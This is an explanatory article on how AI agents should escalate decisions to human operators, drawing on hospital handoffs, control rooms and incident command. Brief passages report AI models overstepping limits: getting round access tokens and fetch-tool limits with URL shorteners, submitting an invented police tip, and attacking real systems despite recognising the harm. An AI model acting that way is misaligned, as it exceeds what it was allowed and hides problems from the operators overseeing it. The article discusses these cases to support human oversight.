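# What makes a good escalation from an AI agent to a human operator

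## What an escalation is and what it asks of the operator

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a goal, such as repairing a program, answering a customer or driving a car. Most agents eventually face a decision that they cannot or should not make alone. An *escalation* is when an agent passes a decision, question or task to a person, the *operator*, who must then decide or act on it. How well the operator decides depends partly on the operator, but also on the message's information, wording and timing.

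Agents now work for hours unattended, so an escalation may be the only time a person looks at the work before it takes effect. They also continue when they should stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the unintended actions of its Claude models into four categories. Two of these involve getting around a limit, one by reaching data behind an access token or a fee and the other by using URL-shortening services to get past limits in a web-fetching tool. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand, override and stop it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, this duty applies from December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

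### Four common forms

Software architects sometimes define escalation more narrowly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as suspending the agent, sending the decision to a higher authority (a person, a more authorised agent or an external workflow) and resuming only when that authority responds. This definition leaves out the many escalations that don't suspend the agent, such as when it asks a question and keeps working on something else, or gives a warning and carries on. The four common forms of escalation differ in what the operator must supply and in what happens if the operator doesn't respond.

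| Form | Example | What the operator supplies | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | "May I delete the 300 records that have no match?" | Permission or refusal for one proposed action | The agent usually waits |
| Clarifying question | "The customer has two open orders and wants to cancel one. Which?" | A missing fact or preference | The agent waits, or picks an answer itself |
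| Warning | "Last night's backup failed. The transfer is still running." | Attention, and a decision whether to intervene | The work goes on |
| Takeover | A customer-service agent passes a live chat to a human representative | Direct control of the task | Nobody is running the task |

A takeover is one kind of *handoff*, the passing of information and responsibility for unfinished work from one party to another. It differs from other handoffs in that the task is still running while the operator takes control.

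The last column of the table covers the *default action*, which is what the agent does if no answer arrives in time. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, includes the default in the question. In its example of the customer with two orders, the agent offers the operator a set of options, waits for a fixed period and then applies the default if the operator hasn't answered. This saves the operator from reviewing the whole task and keeps the agent from guessing silently. The arrangement is only as safe as the default, because cancelling the wrong order may be harder to undo than holding both for an hour.

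### Why the person who steps in is out of practice

The difficulty is much older than AI agents. Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) for industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated what they could and left operators mostly to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. The better the automation, the less practice those operators got. Yet taking over is harder than ordinary work because something has usually gone wrong already, so the operator "needs to be more rather than less skilled".

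Bainbridge distinguished two kinds of skill that fade. One is manual control. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice. The other is knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire by using it and seeing the results, and recall less easily the less they use it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

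Automation can also hide the problem that the operator will have to solve. A controller that compensates for a fault keeps the readings normal until the fault is too large to control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Similarly, when an agent works around a blocked request, the task moves forward and the operator never learns that the request was blocked.

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies of plant operators and pilots, and not all of it applies to AI agents. Manual dexterity hardly matters to someone reading an agent's message. The points about knowledge are more relevant, since an engineer who no longer writes code or a clerk who no longer handles claims has less knowledge to use in judging an agent's question. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on work in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.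 The most successful systems, which rarely need human help, might therefore need the most spending on operator training.

### What the operator has to do

Suppose an agent is four hours into moving a company's customer records to a new database. It finds 300 records with no match and asks whether to delete them.

The operator must first notice the message. Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. The system therefore has to signal the agent's trouble rather than rely on the operator to spot it. But too many signals at once, such as a panel full of flashing lights, confuse people. Timing matters most at this stage, because a message that arrives during demanding work either breaks the operator's concentration or sits unread.

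The operator then has to rebuild a picture of the situation, which is slow. Bainbridge observed that operators who run a process by hand keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have already made about it, more than the raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up. Some operators arrived in the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, and an operator who has to act at once can only act on minimum information. The operator of the database agent also starts without this knowledge, and has to find out where the 300 records came from, whether there is a copy, and what the agent has tried.

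The message can answer some of this in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives a minimum list of contents:

- the original task, word for word
- what the agent has done, what it tried without success and how things stand
- the reason for escalating, with the evidence
- the saved state of the work, so that the agent can resume without starting again
- the agent's suggestion for what to do next, labelled as a suggestion

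The handbook recommends the list but does not test whether people decide better with it. Sending the right material also does not guarantee that anyone has understood it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looked at three customer-service products, from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce, that pass the conversation history or a summary to the human representative. It found no evidence that any of them checks whether the representative has understood.

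Once the operator has some picture of the situation and begins to judge it, the wording of the escalation matters a great deal. "300 obsolete records are ready for deletion" and "300 records have no match, cause unknown" could describe the same discovery, but the first already includes the judgement that the records are obsolete and can be deleted. It invites *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. The AI Act names this tendency and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it, but awareness may not be enough. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and the wording of an escalation is a design choice. Bainbridge also worried that operators cannot check a computer's decisions if it reaches them by methods, or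 at a speed, that they cannot follow. An operator who disagrees then has no way to trace the decision back to the step where the disagreement begins.

The operator also needs to be able to give the answer they judge best. An approval prompt with two buttons doesn't allow "keep the records, but put them in a separate table", which may well be the best answer. Ready-made options make a reply quicker if the right one is among them. The timing of the question involves a trade-off, which *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses for operators who serve several agents at once. Asking early lets the operator reply while the agent works on other parts of the task. But if the agent keeps looking and finds the missing information itself, it spares the operator an interruption and leaves them more attention for the other agents.

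Finally, the operator needs to see what the agent did with the answer. People controlling a process by hand often notice and correct their own mistakes within seconds, because they see the result. Bainbridge pointed to cases where people repeated the same types of error when setting up automatic equipment that gave them too little feedback. An operator who approves the deletion should therefore get a report of how many records the agent deleted and from where, along with access to the *trace*, which lists the agent's steps, tool calls and results.

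The time available for all this depends on the task. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically where this is simple and cheap, and relying on a person only if the process can safely run for the several minutes the person needs to work out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. A database transfer can usually pause until morning, but a car in moving traffic needs a default action that is safe without any help from the operator.

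### Escalating too little and too much

An agent that escalates too little makes decisions that belong to someone else. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one such case from Anthropic's October disclosures. During an automated test, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The model treated that omission as permission and, on a page about an unsolved homicide, filled in the police tip form with an invented sighting. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

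An agent can have doubts about a task and still not escalate. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed several incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In some cases the models had tried to stop the task. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked.

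Escalating too often does less dramatic harm. Work stalls, operators lose time, and they may develop *alert fatigue*, where they pay less attention to warnings because they receive so many unimportant ones. Frequent escalation can also be a symptom of other problems. According to *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, an agent that abstains too often may lack tools or knowledge, or may have unclear policies or badly set limits on its autonomy.

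Two measures describe the balance between escalating too much and too little. *Precision* is the share of escalations that were worth making. *Recall* is the share of cases needing escalation that were escalated. Suppose an agent handles 200 refund requests, of which 10 need a person's decision, and it escalates 20 requests, including 8 of those 10. Its precision is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Escalating all 200 would raise recall to 100% but cut precision to 5%. If the agent escalated only the most obvious case, its precision would be 100% and its recall 10%.

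Recall is harder to measure than precision. A reviewer can count needless questions from the agent's messages, but has to go through the traces of tasks in which the agent never asked to find the questions it missed. Neither figure measures the quality of the message. All 8 of the justified escalations could be perfectly timed and still lead the operator to the wrong refund.

### Horvitz's thresholds for acting, asking and waiting

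*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, is an early formal treatment of this balance. It sets out twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user, and several concern escalation directly. Software should take account of the user's attention when it times a service. It should ask questions to resolve important uncertainties, but consider that it may bother the user needlessly. It should limit the harm from a wrong guess, for example by letting an unanswered question time out. When uncertain, it should do less and do it correctly.

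Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability, p, that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or go ahead and open the calendar. Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if not, so the expected value of acting is:

p × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when unwanted)

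The same formula, with different values, applies to asking and to doing nothing. The program picks whichever option scores highest. This typically produces two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks a question between them, and acts above the upper one.

As an invented example, suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 1, and asking is worth 0.9 and 0.8. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the program should do nothing when p is below about 29%, ask between 29% and 89%, and act above 89%. If the user is busy and an interruption is more disruptive, the values of asking might fall by 0.2, to 0.7 and 0.6. The program should then ask only when p is between about 57% and 67%. It would stay silent in some cases where it would have asked before, and act without asking in others. The second change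 is more worrying when the action is hard to undo.

Horvitz also used LookOut to record how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar. The delay grew with the length of the message, along an S-shaped curve. The program could use this pattern to hold back its offer until the user had probably finished reading.

The stakes in LookOut were low because a wrong guess only opened an unwanted calendar for someone who was already reading the relevant email. An agent's operator is usually doing something else, and the agent's mistake may delete a database table. The calculation still applies, but it needs a reliable estimate of p and a realistic estimate of how bad the worst outcome would be. Researchers now try to train models to judge for themselves when a question is worth the interruption.

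## Hospital shift handoffs: what the message should contain

An agent that escalates has to choose what to tell the operator. Doctors face a similar choice at shift changes, when they hand over patients the incoming doctor may never have met. If the outgoing doctor forgets to mention a pending test or a likely complication, the patient may be harmed. Hospitals have therefore tried to standardise what doctors say at handoffs, and researchers have counted errors before and after the change.

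Handoffs that follow no standard can leave out much of the essential information. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, analysed a simulated Friday-evening handoff with 30 doctors in Geneva, only two of whom had any handoff training. Each doctor looked after six patients and then handed them over to a colleague. Three senior doctors had listed the essential information for each patient. On average, participants passed on about 52% of it, and about 63% of what they said was not on the list. Experienced doctors did no better than residents, who are still in specialist training. Experts disagree about what is essential, so another panel might have produced different percentages.

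### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS is a mnemonic for these conversations, developed by a team under the paediatrician Amy Starmer. It has five parts, which the doctors go through in order:

- Illness severity: the outgoing doctor first says whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", meaning someone who may get worse. The incoming doctor then knows whom to see first, which matters when one person covers a hundred patients at night.
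- Patient summary: this covers why the patient came in, what has happened since, the current assessment and the plan. It saves the incoming doctor from piecing the case together from the notes or repeating tests.
- Action list: this gives the remaining tasks, with a time and a responsible person for each. It prevents the gap that opens when each doctor thinks the other is doing something.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: the outgoing doctor says what might go wrong and what to do about it, for example "if she develops a fever, take blood cultures". The person who knows the patient does this thinking in advance, so the other doesn't have to improvise at 3 a.m.
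- Synthesis by the receiver: the incoming doctor sums up what they heard, asks questions and repeats the main tasks. This *read-back* exposes misunderstandings while the outgoing doctor is still there to correct them.

Doctors rarely do all of this unprompted. In Geneva, 97% of the handoffs began with the patient summary rather than severity, and 54% contained no contingency planning. When the participants received their own patients at the start of the simulation, they all asked questions, but only one summarised what they had heard, and only for one patient. Huber and colleagues cite a study in which the most important point about a patient did not get across in 60% of cases, although the outgoing doctor was convinced that the colleague had understood.

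The parts differ greatly in length. In the experts' version, severity made up 2% of the items and the patient summary 72%. The experts did not state severity for four of the eight cases and gave no contingency plan for three. I-PASS therefore works better as a list of things to consider than as a form with five required fields.

### SBAR: a shorter format for calling someone to act

SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. It suits a call in which one person needs another to act. A nurse might phone a doctor and say that a patient's blood pressure has dropped to 80 over 50 (situation), that he had bowel surgery yesterday (background), that he may be bleeding (assessment) and that the doctor should come now (recommendation).

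SBAR has no separate part for a read-back or for what to do if the plan fails. The nurse can manage without these more easily than a doctor going off shift, because the nurse stays with the patient and can ring again. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of I-PASS wanted to address limitations of simpler formats such as SBAR. However, the main I-PASS studies compare hospitals before and after they adopted it, not I-PASS with SBAR. Their results are evidence that I-PASS improves on what those hospitals did before, but they provide little evidence about which format is better.

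An approval prompt or a clarifying question resembles the nurse's call, since the agent keeps the task and only needs an answer. A takeover is closer to a change of shift. But a question can also need the longer format if the operator may read it hours later, or if the agent will act on its own if it gets no answer.

### The nine-hospital study

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. None had a standard handoff programme at the start. Each hospital recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then recorded errors again during the same six months of the following year. The hospitals started in three waves between 2011 and 2013.

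The mnemonic was only one of seven components of the I-PASS programme. Residents also attended a two-hour workshop, spent an hour practising handoffs through role-play and completed a computer module. Senior doctors had their own training, and used forms to observe handoffs and give feedback. A campaign with a logo and posters promoted the change. Every patient was to have both a spoken and a written handoff, and the hospitals built the I-PASS headings into their electronic records or word-processing templates.

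To find errors, a research nurse at each hospital went through the wards' medical records and orders five days a week, along with incident reports, reports from ward nurses and daily surveys of the residents. Two doctors then classified each suspected incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. They agreed about 70% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

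Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning errors that harmed a patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The spoken handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before, and residents spent about the same amount of time with patients and at the computer.

The improvement was uneven. Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, but medication errors, the largest category, hardly changed. Error rates fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one of the other three, handoffs improved but the error rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100, a change that could be due to chance.

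A before-and-after study has no control group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the programme. Errors may already have been falling, or the hospitals may have changed something else in the same months. Residents may also take more care when they know someone is watching. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot prove cause and effect, but they think the programme is the most likely explanation. Handoffs became more complete on all 14 measures, while unpreventable harm stayed at about 3 events per 100 admissions. A general improvement in patients' health, or a less careful search for incidents, would probably have lowered that figure too. However, the nurses who collected the data knew whether the programme had started, which may have influenced what they recorded.

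### Later results in 32 hospitals and in orthopaedics

Starmer and several of the same colleagues later took the programme to 32 hospitals, 20 academic and 12 community, where outside coaches supported each hospital for 18 months. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023) covers 2,735 residents, mostly in internal medicine and paediatrics. The number of handoff-related adverse events these residents reported fell by 47%. According to Harvard Medical School's *Improved Hospital Handoffs Cut Adverse Events Almost Half*, the hospitals received much less financial and administrative support than those in the 2014 study, so the conditions were more realistic.

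The 2014 figures come from nurses searching the records for errors of every kind, while the later 47% comes from residents reporting harm that they linked to a handoff. The 47% therefore does not mean that the programme worked better the second time. Residents who have just had handoff training may also be less inclined to blame a handoff when something goes wrong.

In one orthopaedic study, handoffs improved but patient outcomes did not change significantly. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) adapted I-PASS for two trauma centres. They added headings for antibiotics and blood thinners because staff said that colleagues often explained these badly. After 18 months, eight of the nine elements they measured appeared significantly more often in written handoffs, and 60% of surveyed staff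 thought the change had reduced errors and near misses. However, rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not change significantly among the 1,984 patients studied.

The better handoffs may still have had an effect. Stenquist and colleagues point out that they had far fewer patients than the 2014 study, that readmissions have many other causes, and that they could not afford to have nurses search the records for errors. Their programme was also less intensive, with instructions and reminders sent mostly by email. And their scoring recorded whether each element was present, not whether it was accurate, so a handoff with the wrong dose would still have scored full marks for including a medication plan.

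Anyone who measures or trains an agent's escalations faces the same problem. Checking whether a message contains five headings is easy, and a model could learn to fill all five with plausible but mistaken content. A better measure would compare the operator's decision with the correct one and record how long the decision took. That requires cases where the right answer is known, just as the 2014 study needed nurses and doctors to establish which incidents were errors.

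### Whether the format or the training did the work

The nine hospitals introduced all the components at once, so Starmer and colleagues could not tell which mattered most. Hospitals that introduced only some of them provide limited evidence on this question.

*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital in Atlanta that adopted the I-PASS headings and a chat message but not the full training programme. Staff used the written template 45% of the time and stopped using it when the pilot ended. In interviews, some complained of writing notes that the night staff never read. Several preferred the hospital's existing chat system because it let them get confirmation from the other person. Staff also wanted to restrict written handoffs to patients who were at risk or needed follow-up. The researchers interviewed only 13 people,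 most of them fully qualified doctors, so residents might have reacted differently.

Training doesn't always work at the first attempt either. In *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine*, Osman, Hamed and colleagues (2025) audited a hospital in Dongola, Sudan, before and after workshops, role-play and checklists. The share of handoffs with a summary statement rose from 11% to 93%, but the share with a summary by the receiver fell from 38% to 3%. Receiver summaries reached 88% only after further training and feedback. Osman, Hamed and colleagues suggest that junior doctors may hesitate to question their seniors or repeat instructions back to them. At the Khartoum hospital audited by Osman Ahmed and colleagues, read-back rose from 67% to 96% after about two weeks of daily sessions. Neither audit measured harm to patients.

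The trade article *I-PASS Reduces Harm and Improves Communication* reports that full adoption typically takes two or three years. Christopher Landrigan, a co-author of the 2014 study, says in the article that harmful errors usually fall by 30% to 50% "when this program is implemented effectively". That condition excludes hospitals like the one in Atlanta, where staff stopped using the template. For human teams, the evidence therefore supports the whole programme more than the headings alone.

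The balance may be different for software, which doesn't get tired of filling in templates. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks and then blocked them, for example by making the source folder read-only. The agents could ask for help by filing a ticket with fields for the obstacle, the evidence, the attempted fixes, the reason for needing help, the help required and the condition for resuming work. All 3,149 tickets fully described the help required, and 99.7% fully described the obstacle. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, such as which changes it had made and whether it had tested them.

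None of the fields was specifically for that progress. The models filled in the fields they were given and often left out other information, so changing the form may be an easy way to improve an agent's message. Chen and colleagues recommend adding prompts for saved changes, unfinished work and the state of testing. The evidence is weaker because the judge was itself a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and no engineer had to act on the tickets. The judge could not see which model had written a ticket, but it rated those from GPT-5.6 Terra highest, possibly because it prefers its own style. It judged 92% of them sufficient for the recipient to act on, compared with 53% for Kimi K2.5.

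A better form also doesn't make the operator pay attention to the message. Atlanta's night staff reportedly ignored complete notes, and an operator can ignore a complete message too.

### A worked example: merging customer records

Suppose a retailer has bought a competitor and asks an agent to merge the two customer lists. The agent may combine records that agree, but must ask before deleting any that conflict. It finds 60 pairs of records that share an email address but have different names and delivery addresses. A poor escalation might read:

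> "I've nearly finished merging the customer lists. I found 60 outdated duplicates. Delete them to complete the merge? Yes / No"

The first two sentences are a patient summary with very little detail, and the question is an action list with one item. The message contains no severity, contingency plan or read-back. The phrase "outdated duplicates" also assumes the records should be deleted, which is the decision the operator is supposed to make, and an operator who presses "No" can't tell what the agent will do next.

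A good escalation gives the operator the means to disagree:

| I-PASS element | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | "I need a decision by 17:00 today on 60 pairs of conflicting customer records. I have not deleted any of them. Nine of the older records have open orders, and the only backup expires on Sunday." |
| Patient summary | "You asked me to merge the two lists into one record per customer, and to ask before deleting any that conflict. I found 12,000 pairs that share an email address and have combined 11,940. In the other 60, the names and delivery addresses differ. In 42 of these, both records have orders from the past year, so they may belong to two people who share an email address. I tried to compare phone numbers, but most are missing." |
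| Action list | "Please choose: (A) keep both records in all 60 pairs; (B) keep both in those 42 pairs and delete the older record in the other 18; or (C) give me a different instruction. I suggest A, because I can't tell which pairs are the same person. I will then finish the merge and send you a list of the changes." |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | "If you haven't answered by 17:00, I will keep both records in all 60 pairs. Some customers may then get tomorrow's mailing twice. If you choose B, I will still keep any record with an open order and ask you about it." |
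| Synthesis by the receiver | "Before I delete anything, I will send you the list of records your answer covers and wait for you to confirm it." |

The severity statement gives the deadline, the open orders and the backup, all of which the operator can check. A label such as "high risk" would be less useful unless both sides knew what it meant. Doctors have this difficulty too. Stenquist and colleagues found that staff classed only 1.6% of orthopaedic patients as "watchers". The researchers thought this was probably too few and noted that the categories have no formal definition.

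The contingency plan is especially useful here because it makes a missing reply harmless. A customer who receives two catalogues is better off than one whose order disappears. The operator can also see from the plan what sending a second catalogue will cost, so a busy person can reasonably decide not to reply.

However, the good message is more than ten times as long as the poor one, and an operator who receives forty a day may stop reading them, much as the Atlanta doctors resented full notes on stable patients. The agent could show only the first row and the options, and let the operator open the rest. For a trivial conflict, such as two spellings of a street name, the agent should probably keep both versions and mention them in its final report.

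### The handoff packages proposed for agents

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes some of the same information in its list of the minimum contents of an escalation. The table compares that list with I-PASS and the four things Chen and colleagues looked for in a ticket.

| I-PASS | *The Hitchhiker's Guide* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | No separate item | No separate item |
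| Patient summary | Original task; progress, failed attempts and current state | Obstacle; progress |
| Action list | Suggested next steps | Help required |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | No separate item | Partly: condition for resuming work |
| Synthesis by the receiver | None | None |
| No equivalent | Reason for escalating; saved state of the work | None |

The *Guide*'s two additions, the reason for escalating and the saved state, make sense for software. A doctor hands over because the shift has ended, so nobody needs to ask why. An agent may escalate because it is stuck, doubts its assumptions or lacks a necessary capability, and the *Guide* recommends a different response to each. If the merging agent is stuck, the operator might suggest another way to match records, but if it lacks access to the order system, only someone with the right permissions can help. The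 saved state matters because an agent's working memory may be gone by the time the operator replies, whereas a patient is still in bed after the doctor leaves.

The list would be stronger if it included severity and a default action. The *Guide* comes closer in its example of a system that advises on blood glucose. When the component that checks the advice scores its confidence in a recommendation below 70%, it passes on the recommendation, the specific safety concern, the score and a more conservative alternative.

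Other proposals differ mainly in how much information the operator receives. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes sending the full conversation log, the original request, any partial results and the state of the task, plus a readable summary of what the agent was trying to do and what triggered the handoff. Including the full log makes omissions less likely, but the operator has to find the important parts in it.

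*Handoff Debt* (2026) gives an example of a note from one coding agent to another. The first part lists recorded facts, such as which files changed and the result of the last test. The second gives the previous agent's understanding of the problem, its remaining uncertainty and its recommended next step. Separating facts from interpretation would also help a human operator. In the merging example, ordinary code could count the conflicting pairs and open orders from the database, so the counts would not rely on the model's recall. The operator would then know that "they may belong to two people" is the model's interpretation and deserves more scrutiny. Separating them this way partly addresses accuracy, which the orthopaedic scoring left out.

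### What replaces the read-back

None of these packages includes a read-back by the operator, which is the hardest part of I-PASS to reproduce when the sender is software. On a ward, the outgoing doctor checks the colleague's summary against what they know about the patient and corrects any mistakes. The customer-service products that *Understanding-First AI Engineering* examined pass on context with no evident check of this kind.

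*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* includes a weaker safeguard. When a person hands over work at the end of a shift, the next participant has to accept it before the system reassigns the tasks. People can accept a task without understanding it, but accepting it does settle who is responsible. Confusion about who was responsible was the most common communication problem in the orthopaedic department's safety reports from before the new format.

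The good escalation above ends with a read-back in the opposite direction, in which the agent repeats the operator's instruction. This would let the operator catch the mistake if the agent took "delete the older ones" to cover all 60 pairs when the operator meant 18. But an operator who wrongly believes that the records are duplicates would still confirm the list.

Because a click can't show whether the operator has understood, the agent could ask them to say in a sentence what will happen to customers who share an email address, then compare the answer with the records. Many operators would find this tiresome, and the Dongola audit shows how quickly even doctors drop the read-back without reinforcement. This check is probably worth the effort only for serious decisions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting the records after the backup has expired.

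## Control rooms and on-call engineers: handing over a problem in progress

A fault on a spacecraft or a failing website may change while someone is explaining it, whereas a doctor can usually summarise a patient in two or three minutes, and the summary will still be true when it ends. Whoever takes over has to catch up with a changing problem and find out who is allowed to act on it.

### How control rooms change shifts

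Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, looked for 21 handoff strategies at NASA's space shuttle mission control, Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They used notes from earlier studies, which covered 422 hours of observation. The list of strategies came partly from one of those studies, Patterson and Woods's *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, and partly from brainstorming. For each workplace, the original observer searched the notes for evidence of each strategy, and a second person who knew the setting checked the interpretation.

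The handoffs lasted one to five minutes in the ambulance centre and ten to fifteen at the nuclear plants. All were face-to-face conversations, and in every workplace the incoming person also looked at the current state of the system, which staff at the nuclear plants called "walking the board". In three of the four settings, incoming staff read recent log entries before the conversation, which left more time to discuss what the log didn't show. A map showed where each ambulance was, so dispatchers mentioned exceptions instead of reciting each position. These included a wrong position on the map or an ambulance with a broken stretcher.

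Questions in a handoff can check information as well as fill gaps. Of 75 questions in 16 mission control handoffs, eight were attempts to catch errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" The person taking over is well placed to ask this because they haven't spent the shift committed to one explanation. An agent's message should therefore give the operator a way to ask questions before deciding.

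In mission control, the outgoing team also explained its stance on possible changes of plan. One controller thought a power unit with a hydraulic leak should stay off during the shuttle's return to Earth. Knowing this, the incoming controller could defend the recommendation if someone reopened the decision. Patterson and colleagues did not see outgoing teams do this in the other three settings.

Everyone could see who was in charge because the incoming person took over the seat at the desk or began answering the audio channel. One ambulance dispatcher called it "almost insulting" to plug in headphones too early. Staff finished short critical tasks before handing over. In mission control, the two controllers then worked side by side for an hour so the outgoing one could correct misunderstandings.

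Nobody used a read-back or went through topics in a fixed order, although both are part of I-PASS. *Conceptualizing handover strategies at change of shift in the emergency department*, a later study using the same list, found no complete read-backs either. The controllers had other ways to catch a mistake, including questions, colleagues who overheard the update and the hour of overlap. An operator reading an agent's message at home has none of these, so a read-back may be more valuable there.

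Watching experienced people work shows what they do, including habits that a designer might never think of, such as the etiquette of headphones. Finding out which habits prevent accidents also requires comparing handoffs with and without them. Patterson and colleagues did not evaluate whether any of the strategies worked, and they may have missed some because the notes they used were taken for other purposes.

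### Incident command in software companies

When an online service fails, monitoring software *pages* the engineer on call, sending an alert meant to interrupt them immediately, even at night. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering (keeping large services running), uses an invented outage to explain what should happen next. In the first version, an engineer called Mary investigates as one datacentre after another stops working. A colleague she hasn't spoken to tries a fix of his own and crashes the remaining servers.

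Google names an *incident commander*, who tracks the overall situation and assigns the other roles. Only the operations team may change the system. The commander's most important duty is to keep a live document that several people can edit, with the most important information at the top. O'Reilly's *Example Incident State Document* reproduces one from Google. It includes a summary, the current and next commanders, the time of the last update and the conditions for closing the incident.

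In the second version of the outage, Mary restores an older release of the software and it doesn't help. The commander adds this to the document, so engineers who join later know not to try it again. The planning role includes tracking how the system differs from its normal state so the team can restore it afterwards. A failed fix can leave changes behind, and the next person needs to know about them too.

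At the end of the workday, the outgoing commander says, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the other person firmly accepts. The team then tells everyone else working on the incident about the handover.

Companies also decide in advance which alerts may page someone, commonly reserving pages for urgent problems that need human judgement and putting the rest in a queue for working hours. Some require each alert to come with instructions. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a team that required every automated alarm to link to a page explaining what it meant, how to verify it and what to do, with a history of related cases.

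Google's chapter has similar rules for declaring an incident, which brings in the whole command structure. One team declares an incident if it needs a second team's help, if customers can see the outage, or if the problem is still unsolved after an hour of concentrated analysis. An agent could use the same tests. The time limit would be especially useful because software can keep trying failed fixes all night. The right limit depends on how much harm the problem does while the agent works on it, and an hour would be far too long if customers were losing money every minute.

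### What newcomers lack in a real outage

Laura Maguire (2019), in *ACM Queue*, describes an outage in which users began reporting errors at 9:22 a.m. and five engineers were checking logs and dashboards a minute later. In less than seven minutes, the team proposed eight explanations, then investigated and discarded five of them. An engineer who joined then without knowing which explanations had been discarded could have wasted time investigating them again.

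Getting the list to newcomers is hard. If they ask for a briefing, they interrupt the people fixing the problem. If they read the chat log instead, they have to search it for the decisions and the explanations still under consideration. Specialists often join late, when there is least time for either. Some engineers move to private channels so that they can think, which leaves everyone else uninformed.

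Maguire is also more sceptical than Google about incident command. Maguire argues that a commander has to follow the technical details while directing a growing group of people, and may become a bottleneck in a fast-moving outage. The article draws on observations of critical incidents and the reviews written after them, whereas Google's chapter illustrates its method with an invented case. But Maguire gives no figures for how often commanders slow the response. Both accounts give reasons to keep an up-to-date summary that newcomers can read without interrupting anyone, and an agent can write one more easily than a busy engineer.

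### What security analysts need to judge an alarm

Analysts in security operations centres face a related problem many times a day when they decide which alarms from a company's network-monitoring software indicate a real attack. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The figure in the title is one analyst's estimate, not a measured rate.

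The interviews suggest that most of these "false" alarms are what analysts call *benign triggers*. The software detects what it was designed to detect, but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold "drop tables", apparently a kind of folding furniture, and every sale set off an alarm because the same words form a database command that deletes data.

To recognise an alert triggered by legitimate activity, analysts need to know what the machine does, where it sits in the network and what has changed recently. One team investigated a flood of unusual traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. Analysts also need to know the customer's business, because a sudden lack of traffic on a Friday may look suspicious if they don't know that the customer doesn't work on Fridays.

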